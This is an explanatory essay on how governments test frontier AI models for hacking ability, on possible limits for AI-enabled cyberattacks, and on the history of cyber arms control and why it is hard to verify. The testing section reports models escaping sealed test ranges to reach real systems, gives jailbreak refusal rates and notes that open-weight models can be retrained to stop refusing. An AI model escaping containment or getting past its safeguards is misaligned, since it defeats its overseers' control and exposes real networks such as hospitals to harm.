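# Government testing of AI models for cyberattack ability and the search for limits on AI-enabled attacks

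## What governments test, and what they ask others to limit

Several governments now test how well frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can break into computer networks. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models from the American company OpenAI had broken into AISI's hardest test network without human help. In September, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Some observers likened it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

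Britain and the United States are testing AI models for an ability that their own intelligence agencies use against foreign networks. The United States is also discussing the dangers of AI with the rival it most wants to outdo. Whether this is a contradiction depends partly on which offices test the models and which break into networks, and even more on what a government means when it asks for limits.

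### The basic concepts, in an imagined hospital

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a city hospital's computer network and copies a politician's medical file. This is cyber espionage. Everything keeps working, and the staff may never notice. If the same service locks the patient records so that surgeons cannot open them, it has carried out a cyberattack. Both are cyber operations, which are acts by a state or a group inside someone else's computer systems.

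News reports often call both spying and sabotage "attacks", but governments care about the difference. States have always spied on one another and mostly tolerate it, whereas shutting down a hospital can kill people. The hospital's technicians may not be able to tell which one an intruder intends, because both begin with a break-in, and an intelligence service that broke in to spy can later decide to do damage. The term "offensive cyber capability" therefore covers the ability to find a way into computer systems and act there without permission, whatever the purpose. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to raise the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations more than to change their goals.

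Many intrusions start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software. If the company that makes the hospital's records program knows about a flaw, it can issue a repair, and installing the repair protects the hospital from attacks that use that flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no repair exists. An exploit is working code that uses a flaw. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are different skills, and a test can measure one without the other. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives the model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit.

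Companies also use these words in the thresholds they set for themselves. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical", one step above "High", if the model can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. This emphasis on zero-days might understate the danger that ordinary neglect poses to a hospital. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, attributed the danger to flaws that people have tolerated for years and that AI can now find and exploit in bulk.

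It would be irresponsible to test whether a model could break into a hospital by letting it try, so testers use a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks without touching real systems. The range is meant to be sealed, but during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems in the course of security tests, mostly by basic means, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In October a group of US federal agencies issued voluntary guidance on how developers should contain the models they test. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

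Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users ask, and restricting or closing suspicious accounts. AISI tested the two OpenAI models with these safeguards switched off, so its result shows what the models can do, which is more than a member of the public could readily get from them.

These safeguards work only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own computer. A person who wanted to break into the hospital could train it to stop refusing, and the developer would not see the requests and would have no account to close and no way to take the model back.

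### Who tests and who operates

AISI belongs to a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and runs no cyber operations. Its closest partner in this work is the NCSC, which advises hospitals, companies and government departments on how to defend themselves. AISI built its hardest range with a private security firm, SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, which intercepts communications and enters foreign systems to gather intelligence. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence jointly run the National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's disruptive operations.

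The United States links model testing more closely to its intelligence agencies. AISI's nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body within the Commerce Department. In July 2026 CAISI joined AISI in testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A month earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, the order told several bodies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They include the Treasury, NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA). The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials,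 determines whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", so CAISI does not decide alone which models deserve the government's special attention.

The NSA protects sensitive government systems and gathers signals intelligence abroad, partly by entering foreign networks. It shares Fort Meade, Maryland, with US Cyber Command, the military's arm for cyber operations, and one officer has usually led both. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models, but he did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA and CISA also led the group of federal agencies that issued the October guidance on containing models under test.

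China's cyber operations come mainly from the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, and from the armed forces. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a US defence contractor with an interest in how large the threat appears, and its wording ("suspected", "reportedly") is cautious. Whether or not these reports are accurate, China and the United States both conduct cyber operations and are now discussing AI incidents with each other.

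### Five meanings of "limits"

A proposal to limit AI-enabled attacks can cover building a capability, releasing a model, using it, choosing an operation's targets or reporting incidents. These five kinds of rule apply to different people at different times, and a government can accept one while refusing the rest.

Limits on building are the most ambitious. A company would agree not to train a model to have strong offensive abilities, or a state would agree not to develop such models or stockpile exploits. But a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's records program for an intruder can also find it for the program's maker to repair, so a ban on the ability would take it away from both. American policy has so far gone the other way. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the June order expressly states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing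 a new model.

Limits on release assume that the capability exists and concern who may have it and when. Under the June order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier plan had contemplated 90 days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised the voluntary framework in early August. Participation is formally optional, but the Mondaq analysis suggests that it may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that declined could face security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The moment of release matters most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall them afterwards.

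Once a model is in circulation, the remaining option is to restrict what people do with it. Limits on use include a developer's safeguards, criminal law and the rules a state sets for its own agencies. These limits are hard to set because a technician checking a hospital's defences and a stranger trying to get past them may type identical words. Developers therefore consider the user as well as the request. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter limits on its Astra model to accounts that it judges to be higher-risk. It also reports that, in its own tests of attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of these requests.

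A limit on targets need not mention AI. States might agree that nobody may disable a hospital, whether the operation relies on a frontier model or on human operators alone. Every party could comply while keeping its tools, tests and operators. The drawback is that the limit applies only after a capability exists, and enforcing it requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out the operation. A rule against disabling hospitals would also not restrict spying on them unless it explicitly covered espionage.

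Duties to report oblige a government or a company to tell others when something has gone wrong, but they don't forbid anything. If a model under test in one country escaped its test range and turned up in a hospital network in another, a prompt call might keep the second government from mistaking the accident for an attack. Before the September summit, the United States and China had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The White House then announced a channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, whatever its ability. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would call for using the channel and what notice each side would owe the other. Until the two governments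 settle those points, the channel is more a means of communication than a duty to report. Diplomats class such steps as confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without removing any weapons.

### Hypocrisy or prudence

The charge of hypocrisy has considerable support. The director of an agency that breaks into foreign networks decides which American models count as dangerous. The same agency wants to see all of them, and the government may see the strongest ones before most others do. The measuring process is classified. Outside government, Booz Allen's report concludes from the firm's own tests that the United States must "create and sustain cyber overmatch", meaning decisive superiority, and lists continuous measurement of AI capability around the world among the means. An official in Beijing could see a joint British and American test of a Chinese model as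 reconnaissance, and a request for restraint from the same two governments as an attempt to keep a lead.

Governments describe the same activities as ordinary prudence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to defend military, intelligence and civilian government systems. The order also provides for a clearinghouse in which officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would confirm vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. Officials may share their assessments with developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains. In Britain, the NCSC accompanied AISI's December results with a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations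 that the progress of frontier models changed the risk for all of them. A hospital manager can act on that warning, which the government could not have given if it had not tested the models. The worry extends beyond the countries that run the tests, since China's top intelligence official has voiced similar concerns, as Martin's September article on attackers and defenders noted.

Whether a government can test models for cyberattack ability and consistently ask others for limits depends on which of the five limits it wants. It contradicts itself if it trains models to attack while telling its rival not to, but it can test models, keep its cyber operators and propose that everyone leave hospitals alone, as long as it does so too. Deciding what to do with the knowledge that testing produces is harder. If a model finds a zero-day in the hospital's records program during a government test, officials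 can report it to the maker for repair or keep it for an operation abroad. They cannot fully do both, because the repair closes the way in. A clearinghouse suggests a preference for repair, but the NSA's foreign-intelligence mission gives it a reason to hold some flaws back, and outsiders cannot tell how often it does because the process is classified.

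## 1998 to 2022: agreements on state cyber operations and how they held

States negotiated over cyber operations for about 25 years before governments began testing AI models for hacking ability. They restricted some exports, wrote eleven voluntary norms, and discussed a ban on cyber weapons that never got past a first draft. The United States and China also promised not to steal each other's trade secrets.

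### Russia's proposal of 1998

In September 1998 Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, warned the UN Secretary-General of an arms race in "information weapons", which he thought might prove as destructive as weapons of mass destruction. Russia's ambassador to the UN, Lavrov (1998), circulated the warning with a draft resolution in *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*. The draft asked governments whether international law should forbid states to develop, produce or use "particularly dangerous forms" of these weapons. It did not set out the terms of a ban, but under such a rule a state could be in breach merely for building the weapon.

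In *Cyber arms control and resilience*, Tikk attributes the initiative to Russian wariness of American information warfare doctrines. In an earlier history, *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunication* (2012), the same scholar, writing as Tikk-Ringas, reports that Russia had first sought a joint statement from the American and Russian presidents but got much less than it wanted.

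Russia dropped the proposed ban within six weeks. By 28 October, it was asking about legal regimes to secure information systems and fight crime, and no longer about prohibiting weapons (United Nations, 1998). Its revised draft of 2 November, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1998), replaced the legal regimes with "international principles". The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution under the same title, with that weaker wording, on 4 December without a vote (UN General Assembly, 1999).

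The United States and its allies rejected the idea that military uses of information technology needed a convention. Washington called one "completely unnecessary" because the law of armed conflict already governed such uses, and wanted governments to concentrate on crime. Russia also counted information itself among the possible threats, including material that might turn a population against its government. The United States replied that this would give governments a right to block any foreign material they disliked.

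The first UN group of experts, from 15 states, met in 2004 and 2005 but could not agree on a report. Its Russian chairman complained that even with translation the members "spoke different languages". For the next few years, Tikk-Ringas notes, the United States was the only country to vote against Russia's resolution. Cyberattacks hit Estonia in 2007 and Georgia during its war with Russia in 2008, and the Obama administration was then more willing to talk. A second group reached consensus in 2010. By 2012 Russia, which had long insisted on a treaty, was willing to consider non-binding rules.

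### Export controls on "intrusion software"

A smaller group of states tried to restrict the trade in hacking tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 41 members in 2013. The members agree on lists of weapons and sensitive civilian goods, and each member then licenses exports under its own law. The United States, Russia and most European countries belong, but China does not. In December 2013 the members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the lists, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

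Under the definition, intrusion software had to evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and it also had to extract data or make a program follow instructions from outside. The controls covered products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with this software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. The members were trying to regulate spyware vendors' control systems without treating people who carried infected laptops across a border as arms exporters.

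Defenders objected mainly to the part about knowledge. A researcher in Boston who wrote an exploit to prove that a flaw in a hospital's records program mattered might have needed an export licence to explain it to the program's maker in Germany. The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015 and received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Google predicted that it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. The department shelved the draft, and American negotiators returned to talks with the other Wassenaar members.

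In December 2017 the members exempted knowledge shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the controls on products by changing the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The United States began to apply the amended controls in March 2022, more than eight years after it agreed to the original controls.

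The controls let some governments restrict spyware exports. Italy, for example, withdrew the spyware maker Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. But the controls apply only to exports from member states, and Israel, home of the spyware company NSO Group, is not a member. They also don't stop a government's own agencies from building intrusion software, buying it at home or using it.

### The eleven norms of 2015

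At the UN, experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain, agreed in June 2015 on eleven norms of responsible behaviour. In three of the norms, the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) says states should not damage critical infrastructure, harm another country's computer emergency response teams (or use their own teams for attacks), or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations.

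The other eight norms are mostly about good conduct. States should cooperate to keep systems stable, weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone for an incident, exchange information and prosecute criminals, and respect human rights online. They should protect their own infrastructure and help other states whose infrastructure is under attack. They should also encourage people to report vulnerabilities and keep supply chains trustworthy. The supply-chain norm also calls on states to try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, which is the closest the list comes to limiting the tools themselves.

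The infrastructure norm is the most important of the eleven, but its wording is narrow. Under it, a state should not conduct or knowingly support an operation "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. It does not cover accidents, lawful strikes on power stations in wartime, or espionage that leaves services running. The experts left each state to decide which infrastructure it considered critical. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, the norms on infrastructure and emergency teams were the ones the United States had wanted.

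All eleven norms are voluntary. The experts wrote that norms do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows, and they included no way to check compliance and no penalty for violations. The UN General Assembly then called on every member state to be guided by the report.

Two and a half years later the consensus seemed to have broken down. The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017, and in 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival processes, one proposed by Russia and one by the United States. The Russian International Affairs Council counted 109 votes for the Russian proposal. Yet both processes ended in agreement in 2021. The Russian-sponsored process, open to all UN members, reported in March and singled out health care as infrastructure that the norms should protect. The American-sponsored group of experts, which the United Nations had told to start from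 the reports of 2010, 2013 and 2015, reaffirmed the eleven norms in May and added guidance on each. UN talks since then have built on these norms.

In December 2015, five months after the UN published the norms, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In June 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and disrupted two hospitals in Pennsylvania. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* reports that seven governments attributed NotPetya to Russia in February 2018. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. Russia denied responsibility. If the attribution is right, Russia broke the infrastructure norm within six months of its publication, even though a Russian expert had helped write it. Russia reaffirmed the norm in 2021.

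### The US-China understanding on commercial espionage

The United States made a narrower demand of China and applied more pressure. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets from companies such as Westinghouse and US Steel. In the summer of 2015 newspapers reported that the Obama administration was ready to impose sanctions, which threatened to overshadow President Xi Jinping's first summit in Washington. Segal and Laskai recount that China sent one of the Communist Party's most senior officials to negotiate.

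The two presidents announced the result on 25 September. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) also contained a broader statement that neither states nor companies should use illegal methods to gain commercial benefits.

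The promise covered only spying for commercial gain, so the NSA could go on reading a Chinese ministry's email, and Chinese intelligence could do the same to the Pentagon. Obama maintained that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, so by his account it was giving up nothing. China had earlier dismissed the American distinction between acceptable and unacceptable spying as hypocrisy, particularly after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. Now it accepted the distinction, and within two years it had made similar promises to Britain, Australia and the Group of Twenty major economies.

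The two governments agreed to open a hotline for disputes and to hold ministerial talks twice a year, where they would review how well each answered the other's requests for help with investigations. They arranged no inspections. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (The American Presidency Project, 2015), Obama said the question was "are words followed by actions?"

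Most of the public evidence on that question came from companies that sell cybersecurity. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security firm FireEye, covered 72 groups that the firm believed were working from China or for Chinese interests. It identified 262 network intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and May 2016, 182 of them in the United States. FireEye also counted the intrusions active in each month, so one that lasted several months was counted in each of them. This monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

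But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The Cipher Brief put the number of active operations at just over 30 by early 2015 and around two dozen when the presidents met. If its figures are comparable with FCW's, about two-thirds of the fall came before the agreement. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, gave more weight to the rapid drop in thefts from American companies afterwards, to nearly zero. The fall after the agreement was proportionally steeper than the fall before it.

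The software of CrowdStrike, another American security firm, blocked hacking attempts on seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the agreement, as Menn (2015) reported in *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*. The first came the day after the announcement, and PBS quoted one of the firm's founders as saying, "We've seen no change in behavior." This is compatible with FireEye's count, which included only successful intrusions. It may also take longer than three weeks to call off a large espionage programme.

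FireEye regarded the agreement as one influence among several. Xi was bringing the armed forces' scattered cyber units under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to hack on the side. Security firms had exposed Chinese groups in embarrassing detail, and American prosecutors had shown that they would charge individual officers. Segal and Laskai raise the possibility that Beijing had already planned to move the work from the army's conspicuous hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security, and took diplomatic credit for the lull. Some groups may have switched to other victims. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, found that Chinese hacking of Russia's aviation, defence and nuclear sectors almost tripled between January and July 2016.

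Counts of detected intrusions cannot separate these explanations, because the count would fall whether hackers stopped or learned to hide. Some of the best evidence that attacks really fell came from Rob Joyce, an official at the US National Security Agency. In November 2018 he accused China of going "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* Joyce had access to better information than any security firm and no obvious reason to flatter Beijing. A Chinese spokeswoman said his accusation had no factual basis.

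A month later, American prosecutors charged two men with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and through them into clients in at least a dozen countries, in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Rosenstein said this violated China's 2015 commitment, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*. SecurityWeek reported that Britain's foreign secretary accused China of breaking its parallel promises to Britain and the Group of Twenty. Segal, in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, had already described an Australian institute's finding that China was clearly or probably breaching its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany.

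In April 2018, however, an analysis from CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions that plainly broke the agreement's terms. Violations were hard to identify partly because the terms depended on who benefited from the stolen data. In one of FireEye's cases, intruders at an American technology company collected data about navigation software, which could have helped a Chinese manufacturer or the Chinese armed forces. The agreement forbade theft to help the manufacturer and arguably allowed theft to help the armed forces, and FireEye could not tell which this was without seeing who used the data.

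### Which limits states accepted

None of these agreements limits what a state may possess. States accepted limits on targets in the infrastructure norm and on purposes in the US-China understanding. At Wassenaar, they also agreed to limit what companies may sell abroad, but loosened those limits when defenders showed that they needed the same knowledge as attackers. A ban on holding cyber weapons never came close to adoption after Russia's first draft of 1998. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) attributes this partly to the difficulty of counting such weapons and detecting cheating. In Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?*, Helene Pleil, a researcher in Berlin, concluded that governments should ban certain actions and give up on banning tools.

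Even a ban on actions is hard to police. Enforcing a rule about targets requires evidence of who carried out the attack, and enforcing a rule about purposes also requires evidence of motive. When someone switches off a city's electricity, the damage to a protected target is obvious, and the dispute is over who did it. When someone steals trade secrets, investigators may know the thief's name and still be unable to show what the theft was for.

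The two agreements of 2015 also differed in the consequences of a breach. Russia faced no agreed penalty for ignoring the infrastructure norm, while China faced sanctions and a spoiled summit. Chinese intrusions into American companies fell, though they were already falling before the agreement. By 2018 the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods and restricted Chinese investment anyway, and Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have concluded it had little left to gain by keeping its word. This one case has too many overlapping causes to prove that pressure works, but it suggests that China's promise was most reliable while China still had something to lose by breaking it.

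## Why limits on cyber weapons were thought impossible to verify

The proposals to ban cyber weapons failed partly because governments saw no way to verify that the other side was complying. Many scholars agreed. Some of their reasons apply to every kind of weapon, and others come from the nature of software.

### How much inspection each side can accept

Two rivals in an arms race could often keep the same balance of power for less money if they agreed to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they seldom do because the inspections that would prove a state is keeping the agreement can also expose its weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because letting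 inspectors in could settle that fear.

Inspection therefore has a lower and an upper limit. It must be likely enough to expose cheating that the inspected state won't try it. It must also reveal so little that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than break it and use what it has learned. Call the least inspection that reassures one side L, and the most that the other side can tolerate M. An agreement that depends on inspection can exist only if

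L ≤ M

Coe and Vaynman measure both quantities by the probability that inspection would reveal cheating. L is high when a state could arm quickly or would gain a lot from doing so. M is low when inspectors would have to enter places that hold other secrets. If spies and satellites can already detect cheating with a probability of at least L, states don't need inspectors, so M no longer matters.

Iraq in the 1990s shows what happens when L is greater than M. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, and it could have avoided the invasion of 2003 by proving this. The United States needed access to two places to be sure: the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes and also ran his bodyguard. The CIA was trying to overthrow him and had already placed agents in inspection teams. He obstructed the inspectors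 at these sites, and American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons.

Negotiators can sometimes raise M by redesigning the inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept this either. The two governments later agreed to let inspectors monitor a missile factory with a sensor that recognised banned missiles without revealing the design of the others. In 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles.

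### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose country A wants to inspect country B's missile silos. The numbers here are invented, and the arithmetic is simpler than Coe and Vaynman's. B would gain 30 points from an extra silo if A never found it, and lose 70 if A did. If inspection exposes cheating with probability p, B's expected gain from cheating is 30 × (1 − p) and its expected loss is 70 × p. These are equal when p is 0.3. Below that, B is tempted to cheat, so L is 30%.

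M depends on how A might use what it learns. Keeping the agreement is worth 48 points to A, because it saves the cost of an arms race. If inspections caught every violation, A would also learn things about B's defences worth 60 points in a war, and it would learn proportionately less from less thorough inspections. A could therefore gain 60 × p points by turning on B, which exceeds 48 once p passes 0.8, so M is 80%. Any level of inspection between 30% and 80% would support an agreement.

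Now suppose A wants to check B's stock of exploits. B's gain and loss from cheating stay the same, as does the agreement's value to A. But to catch every violation, A's inspectors would have to search the computers of B's intelligence agencies. They would see the exploits, the intended targets and the weak points of B's own networks, which together would be worth 480 points to A. The temptation to turn on B, 480 × p, exceeds 48 points once p passes 0.1. M has fallen to 10% while L is still 30%, so no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

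Satellites could count real missile silos without anyone's permission, which made them easier to check than the invented ones. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with the success of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), after similar talks had failed in 1964. They use cyber weapons as an example of arms that are harder to limit than warships, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods.

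An agreement on exploits would therefore need a lower L, a higher M, or a way to detect cheating from outside. Each reply to the sceptics is an attempt to supply one of these.

### The problem of showing an exploit

An exploit, unlike a missile, may stop working once an inspector has seen it. If country B shows country A's inspectors an exploit for a hospital records program, A can report the flaw to the program's maker, and the exploit will no longer work against hospitals that install the fix. A could also keep the flaw secret and use the exploit against B's hospitals. Borghard and Lonergan point out that inspectors with access to a government's networks would learn where those networks are vulnerable, and that such an inspection might itself violate the agreement it was meant to enforce.

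An exploit can remain useful after it is disclosed. *Keep Dreaming* (Burgers and Robinson, 2018) notes that businesses, governments and operators of critical infrastructure leave known flaws unrepaired for years, and that an industry studies each new repair to work out what the flaw was. A disclosed exploit can therefore still work against a hospital that neglects repairs, and may become available to more people. It is much less useful against a defence ministry that repairs flaws promptly, but an intelligence agency is more likely to have been saving it for that kind of target.

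Governments have struggled to reduce their stocks of undisclosed software flaws even when no foreign inspectors were involved. The United States has an internal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Burgers and Robinson report that the Obama administration committed in 2014 to using it to reduce the stock, and that leaked documents later showed the agencies overriding or ignoring the procedure.

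In *ExTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) used cryptography to design a system that would let several states compare their stocks of security flaws without showing them to one another. Each state describes a flaw in a standard form: the type of weakness, the software or device it affects, and the function in which it occurs. The states' computers then jointly compare the encrypted descriptions. If two states have entered the same flaw, the system reports a match, and everything else stays secret. No central authority has to hold the data, and the system is designed for the case where all but one of the participants may be trying to cheat.

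A match gives both states a reason to have the flaw repaired, because each now knows that a rival could use it too and may be prepared to defeat an attack that relies on it. But the system finds only flaws that at least two states hold, and a state's most valuable exploit is probably one that nobody else has. The calculation also cannot detect an exploit that a state never entered. The descriptions are also imperfect, since two people can describe the same flaw differently or give two flaws the same description.

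Such a system could help rivals dispose of exploits they have in common, but it could not show that a state had stayed below a limit. The disclosure problem therefore remains for any agreement that requires states to declare or surrender their stocks.

### Dual use and the missing definition

A hospital's security tester needs to know how an intruder would get in, and may use the intruder's own tools to find out. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is "dual use" in this sense, with civilian and military applications. The two uses are much harder to tell apart in some technologies than in others. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise and has little civilian use, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and its factory may hold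 many legitimate trade secrets.

Exploits, like the fermenter, have both harmful and legitimate uses. Burgers and Robinson argue that research on zero-days improves both weapons and defences, so a country that restricted it would weaken its own security. They compare such restrictions to the American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. Opponents of those controls published the full code of one banned encryption program as a book and printed another piece of code on a T-shirt. The Wassenaar members had a similar problem in 2013, when their controls on intrusion software threatened to restrict the people who fix security flaws.

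The same overlap makes a cyber weapon hard to define. The European Leadership Network's *Cyber arms control* (2020) calls the lack of agreed terms arguably the biggest problem in deciding what to control. Burgers and Robinson, borrowing from two other scholars, define a cyber weapon as computer code used, or designed to be used, to threaten or cause harm to structures, systems or living beings. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has an exploit for the hospital's records program. The exploit may fall outside this definition if the service designed it only to copy a politician's file, but the same code is a weapon if the service meant to use it to lock the records before an operation. An inspector can't tell which is true by examining the code, because the difference depends on the owner's intent.

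Chemical weapons once posed a similar problem, since many poisons have industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with it through a "general purpose criterion", which allows or bans a chemical according to what its owner intends to do with it and lists the allowed purposes. Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023), in *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, asked experts whether the criterion could work for software. One could not see how prohibitions in this field could work any other way, but warned that intentions are always hard to establish. Another thought the criterion useless unless investigators could find out who was behind an attack.

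Governments have signed treaties without settling every definition. Hansel, Mutschler and Dickow (2018), in *Taming cyber warfare*, cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences despite vague terms. They attribute the treaty to a change in how the two governments understood their own interests. They think norms against certain cyberattacks are possible, but do not conclude that a treaty banning cyber weapons is.

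Negotiators can forbid an act, such as disabling a hospital, without defining the weapon, so the lack of a definition is a weaker objection than its prominence suggests. Dual use is a more serious obstacle because a ban on the tools, however well drafted, would take them away from defenders as well as attackers.

### Copies that nobody can count

Verification usually involves observing, counting or monitoring something, and *Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) finds the established methods hard to apply to software. An expert interviewed for the 2023 study said a cyber programme "could literally be one laptop", whereas a military chemical programme needs hundreds or thousands of tons of poison and a large plant to make it and load it into munitions. That gives inspectors of a chemical programme a lot to look for.

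Destroying an exploit in front of an inspector proves little, since the owner may have another copy. Borghard and Lonergan add that even an accurate count of a state's cyber tools would be a poor measure of its strength. Some tools work against only one system, so a state with a hundred tools may be less dangerous than a state with three. The skill of a state's hackers might be a better measure, but Borghard and Lonergan doubt anyone could write or enforce a limit on it.

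Inspectors also would not know where to look, because people can write malicious software almost anywhere. A thorough inspection would have to cover all of a government's networks, and probably private companies too. Burgers and Robinson report that small firms, most with fewer than a dozen people, already make such tools and sell them to states. Inspectors able to recognise an exploit would also have to come from the industry that makes exploits or defends against them.

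Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector can sometimes raise M by reporting only whether a state is keeping the agreement. Both sides must trust that the inspector is impartial and that the other side has no spies on the inspection team. Even with that trust, neutrality would not help the inspector find a copy of a cyber weapon kept in a drawer.

Nobody has a good answer to this objection for ordinary exploits. It applies less to the computing centres that train frontier AI models, which Daley describes as physical industrial installations that use a great deal of power and depend on a concentrated supply of chips. But anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy those too.

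### Monitoring that looks like an attack

A state that cannot send inspectors might rely on spying instead. American satellites watched Soviet silos for much of the Cold War, and an open silo hatch was a sign that a launch might be near. Burgers and Robinson observe that there is no digital equivalent of the open hatch. An intelligence agency generally has to break into another state's networks to learn what exploits that state holds.

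As Borghard and Lonergan explain, defenders who discover the break-in may be unable to tell whether the intruders are checking compliance, gathering other intelligence or preparing an attack. Intruders in a military network may be able to shut it down, whereas a satellite that photographs a missile silo leaves it unchanged. If the defenders assume an attack is being prepared and retaliate, an attempt to verify the agreement could start the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

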